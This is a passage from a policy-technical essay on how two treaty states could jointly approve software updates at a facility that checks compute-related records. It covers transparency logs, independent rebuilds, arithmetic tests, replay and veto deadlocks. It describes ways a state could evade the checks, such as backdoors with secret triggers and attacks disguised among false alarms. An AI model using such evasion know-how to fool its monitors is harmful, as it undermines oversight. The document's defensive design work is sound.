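A and B should also enter each release in a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose false website certificates, and the Go programming language has one for the hashes of its packages. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results the same way until a single hash covers them all. Changing an old entry would change this final hash. If the log has a million entries, a user needs only about 20 other hashes to check that it contains a particular release.

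The log would show B whether A's company had made a special version of a library for the facility. If the company's other customers use the same binary, outside researchers could find a backdoor in it, and A's own data centres would have to run it too. However, a backdoor with a secret trigger can stay inactive on everyone else's machines.

Aarne and Petrie consider a state that agrees to a new version and then secretly signs an extension for the old one. They suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. They also want chips to refuse older versions, so that nobody can remove an update after proving they installed it. A and B still need a way to undo a faulty update. They can sign the old binaries again under a higher version number, which makes going back another joint decision.

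### A security fix that changes rounding

Suppose the matrix multiplication library from A's company has a flaw. With matrices of certain sizes, it reads past the end of the data and can include leftover data from another record in its sums. The fix splits the sums for these sizes at different points, which also changes the rounding.

This procedure is a hypothetical example assembled mostly from existing parts, and no two states have ever used it to approve an update. It assumes the treaty gives B the library's source code, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for cuBLAS.

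| Step | Who does it | What counts as a pass | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A's company, though either state may propose | Both states get the source, a program that shows the flaw, and the exact new order of additions | Partly: open-source projects share the source and tests, but rarely the order of additions |
| Source review | Each state separately | Reviewers can explain every changed line | Yes, for open code |
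| Rebuild | Each state at home, with its own toolchain | Identical hashes | Yes for most of Debian, but nobody seems to have shown it for a full GPU stack |
| Arithmetic test | Each state, with its own program for ordinary processors | Every bit matches the declared order of additions | As a prototype, for some NVIDIA GPUs |
| Replay of stored records | Both states, at the facility | Changed verdicts stay within agreed limits | Replay exists; the limits are new |
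| Signing | Both governments | Two valid signatures on the same list | The software exists, but no treaty uses it |
| Trial period | Both states, at the facility | Two weeks without an unexplained difference | Companies do this; the rule for flags below is new |

When the states rebuild the update, each should first publish a hash of its result combined with a secret random number. It should reveal the result and the number only after the other state has published its own hash. Otherwise, a state could copy the other's answer without building anything. If the results differ, the states exchange files and look for the cause. If they suspect a compiler, they can test it with diverse double-compiling. Even if the results match, the states have not checked the closed NVIDIA program that produces the GPU's final machine code.

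The arithmetic test partly makes up for this because it checks what the machine code does. For matrix sizes that the fix doesn't affect, the old and new libraries must give identical results, down to the last bit. For the others, B writes a program that adds the numbers in the order A's company declared, and the new library must match its results exactly. Because the company has said in advance how the results will round, it can't later use rounding to explain a difference. B should choose some of the test matrices in secret, though a backdoor with a well-hidden trigger would still pass.

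Next, the facility replays its stored records. Suppose 58 of 40,000 verdicts change, 31 on A's records and 27 on B's, and that 17 of A's 31 change from a flag to a pass. Chance alone would favour A at least this much 36% of the time, so this is no cause for concern. The states might have agreed to stop the update if 23 or more of the 31 changed from a flag to a pass, which would happen by chance about once in 190 updates.

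In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend similar checks for companies that depend on someone else's language model. A company writes down how the model has to behave, tests each type of risk separately, and blocks any update that fails. They warn that strict limits cause false alarms and lenient ones hide real faults. They set their own limits by intuition, but A and B can calculate theirs. If each side's records have the limit above, and the same number of verdicts change each time, 50 honest updates would have about a 41% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

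These limits would not catch one planted change among 31. A and B should therefore treat a record as flagged if either version of the software flags it, until inspectors have looked at the record. A would then gain nothing by turning a flag into a pass. The same rule would apply during the trial period, when both versions read every new record. The old version should run on a separate machine because it still has the flaw.

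One official from each state then signs the list of binaries and settings. At the facility, each state's own controller checks both signatures before the software loads. The low-trust draft includes checking signatures among the jobs simple enough for such a device, however complicated the signed code may be.

If a step fails, the states repeat it on fresh machines, then ask a third state to try. If nobody can explain the failure within 30 days, they reject the update and A's company has to submit another. In the meantime, records of the lengths that trigger the flaw go straight to human inspectors.

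### An urgent patch

This procedure would take weeks, and one side may already be exploiting the flaw that the update fixes. Suppose B finds the flaw and suspects that A has known about it for months. If A didn't know, submitting a patch straight away would show A where the flaw is. B should use its right to pause the facility first, and share the details afterwards.

Unlike a bank, a facility that processes electricity logs and inspection notes could probably close for two weeks, so A and B wouldn't have to rush the patch. But a pause would help a state with something to hide, so the treaty should limit the number of days each side can pause the facility and require extra on-site inspections during that time.

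After the update, the facility replays every record it has read since the flaw first appeared. If A had exploited the flaw with a malformed log, that log would still be in storage, and engineers who now understood the flaw would know what to look for. The draft makes a similar point about repeating old checks with newer software, since an attacker can't know what future software will be able to detect. The risk of later detection strongly deters a state that wants to stay hidden. Replay works only if simple devices outside the main stack hash every record on arrival, because otherwise the attack could erase the evidence. It can't recover secrets that have already leaked.

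### A veto that keeps a flaw open

A state that benefits from a flaw can refuse to sign the fix. Aarne and Petrie would have every version expire, for example after three months, so that nobody can stay on an old one. But a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and let everyone else's chips shut down. They therefore suggest that a majority of the parties could extend the old version's expiry date.

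With only two parties, a majority requires both. If one signature is enough for an extension, the state that exploits the flaw can keep the old version running. If an extension needs both signatures, either state can close the facility by not signing. A third state could cast the deciding vote on extensions, but A and B may not find one that both trust.

It may be more useful to give a cheating state less reason to let the software expire. Aarne and Petrie discuss a restricted set of rules that a chip falls back on when its software expires. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that nobody can patch a flaw in the fallback version without the users' cooperation, which is a serious weakness. A and B could fall back on human inspectors instead. If the software expired, the inspectors would read all the records, and each state would have to accept twice as many site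 visits. A state that vetoed a fix in order to hide a data centre would then face more scrutiny.

This would be slow and expensive, and it would also make secrets harder to protect. As Harack points out, programmers can write code that keeps only the information it needs, but people remember what they have read. A state with many legitimate secrets might accept an unreasonable veto to avoid the extra visits.

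B may also have good reasons for a veto, such as a rebuild that doesn't match. The treaty could require the objecting state to name the step that failed and provide what the other side needs to repeat it. The other side would then soon discover a false claim about a hash. An objection from the source review would be harder to judge, because reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a strange line of code is suspicious.

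### False alarms that hide an attack

Suppose that faulty memory and similar problems cause an average of four unexplained alarms a year. If A adds two attacks that each set off an alarm, the total of six would not look unusual, since accidental faults alone would produce six or more in about one year out of five. An agreed limit on the number of alarms would therefore be of little use. If accidental faults caused only one alarm every ten years on average, two in the same year would be very suspicious, because chance would produce that less than once in 200 years.

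A and B should therefore work hard to reduce false alarms before the facility opens. In the discussion of the low-trust draft, a critic argued that the false-alarm rate limits how confidently any later investigation can assign blame, whoever carries it out.

Exact replay helps the states investigate individual alarms. If a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, the error should disappear when the facility repeats the computation. If the error recurs every time, the cause is probably in the software or the input, and the states should keep investigating until they find it. An attacker could respond with a backdoor that works only some of the time, to mimic faulty memory. But real memory faults tend to recur on the same few machines and should not consistently favour either state. For every unexplained alarm, the facility should therefore record which machine was involved and which state would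 have gained if nobody had noticed the error.
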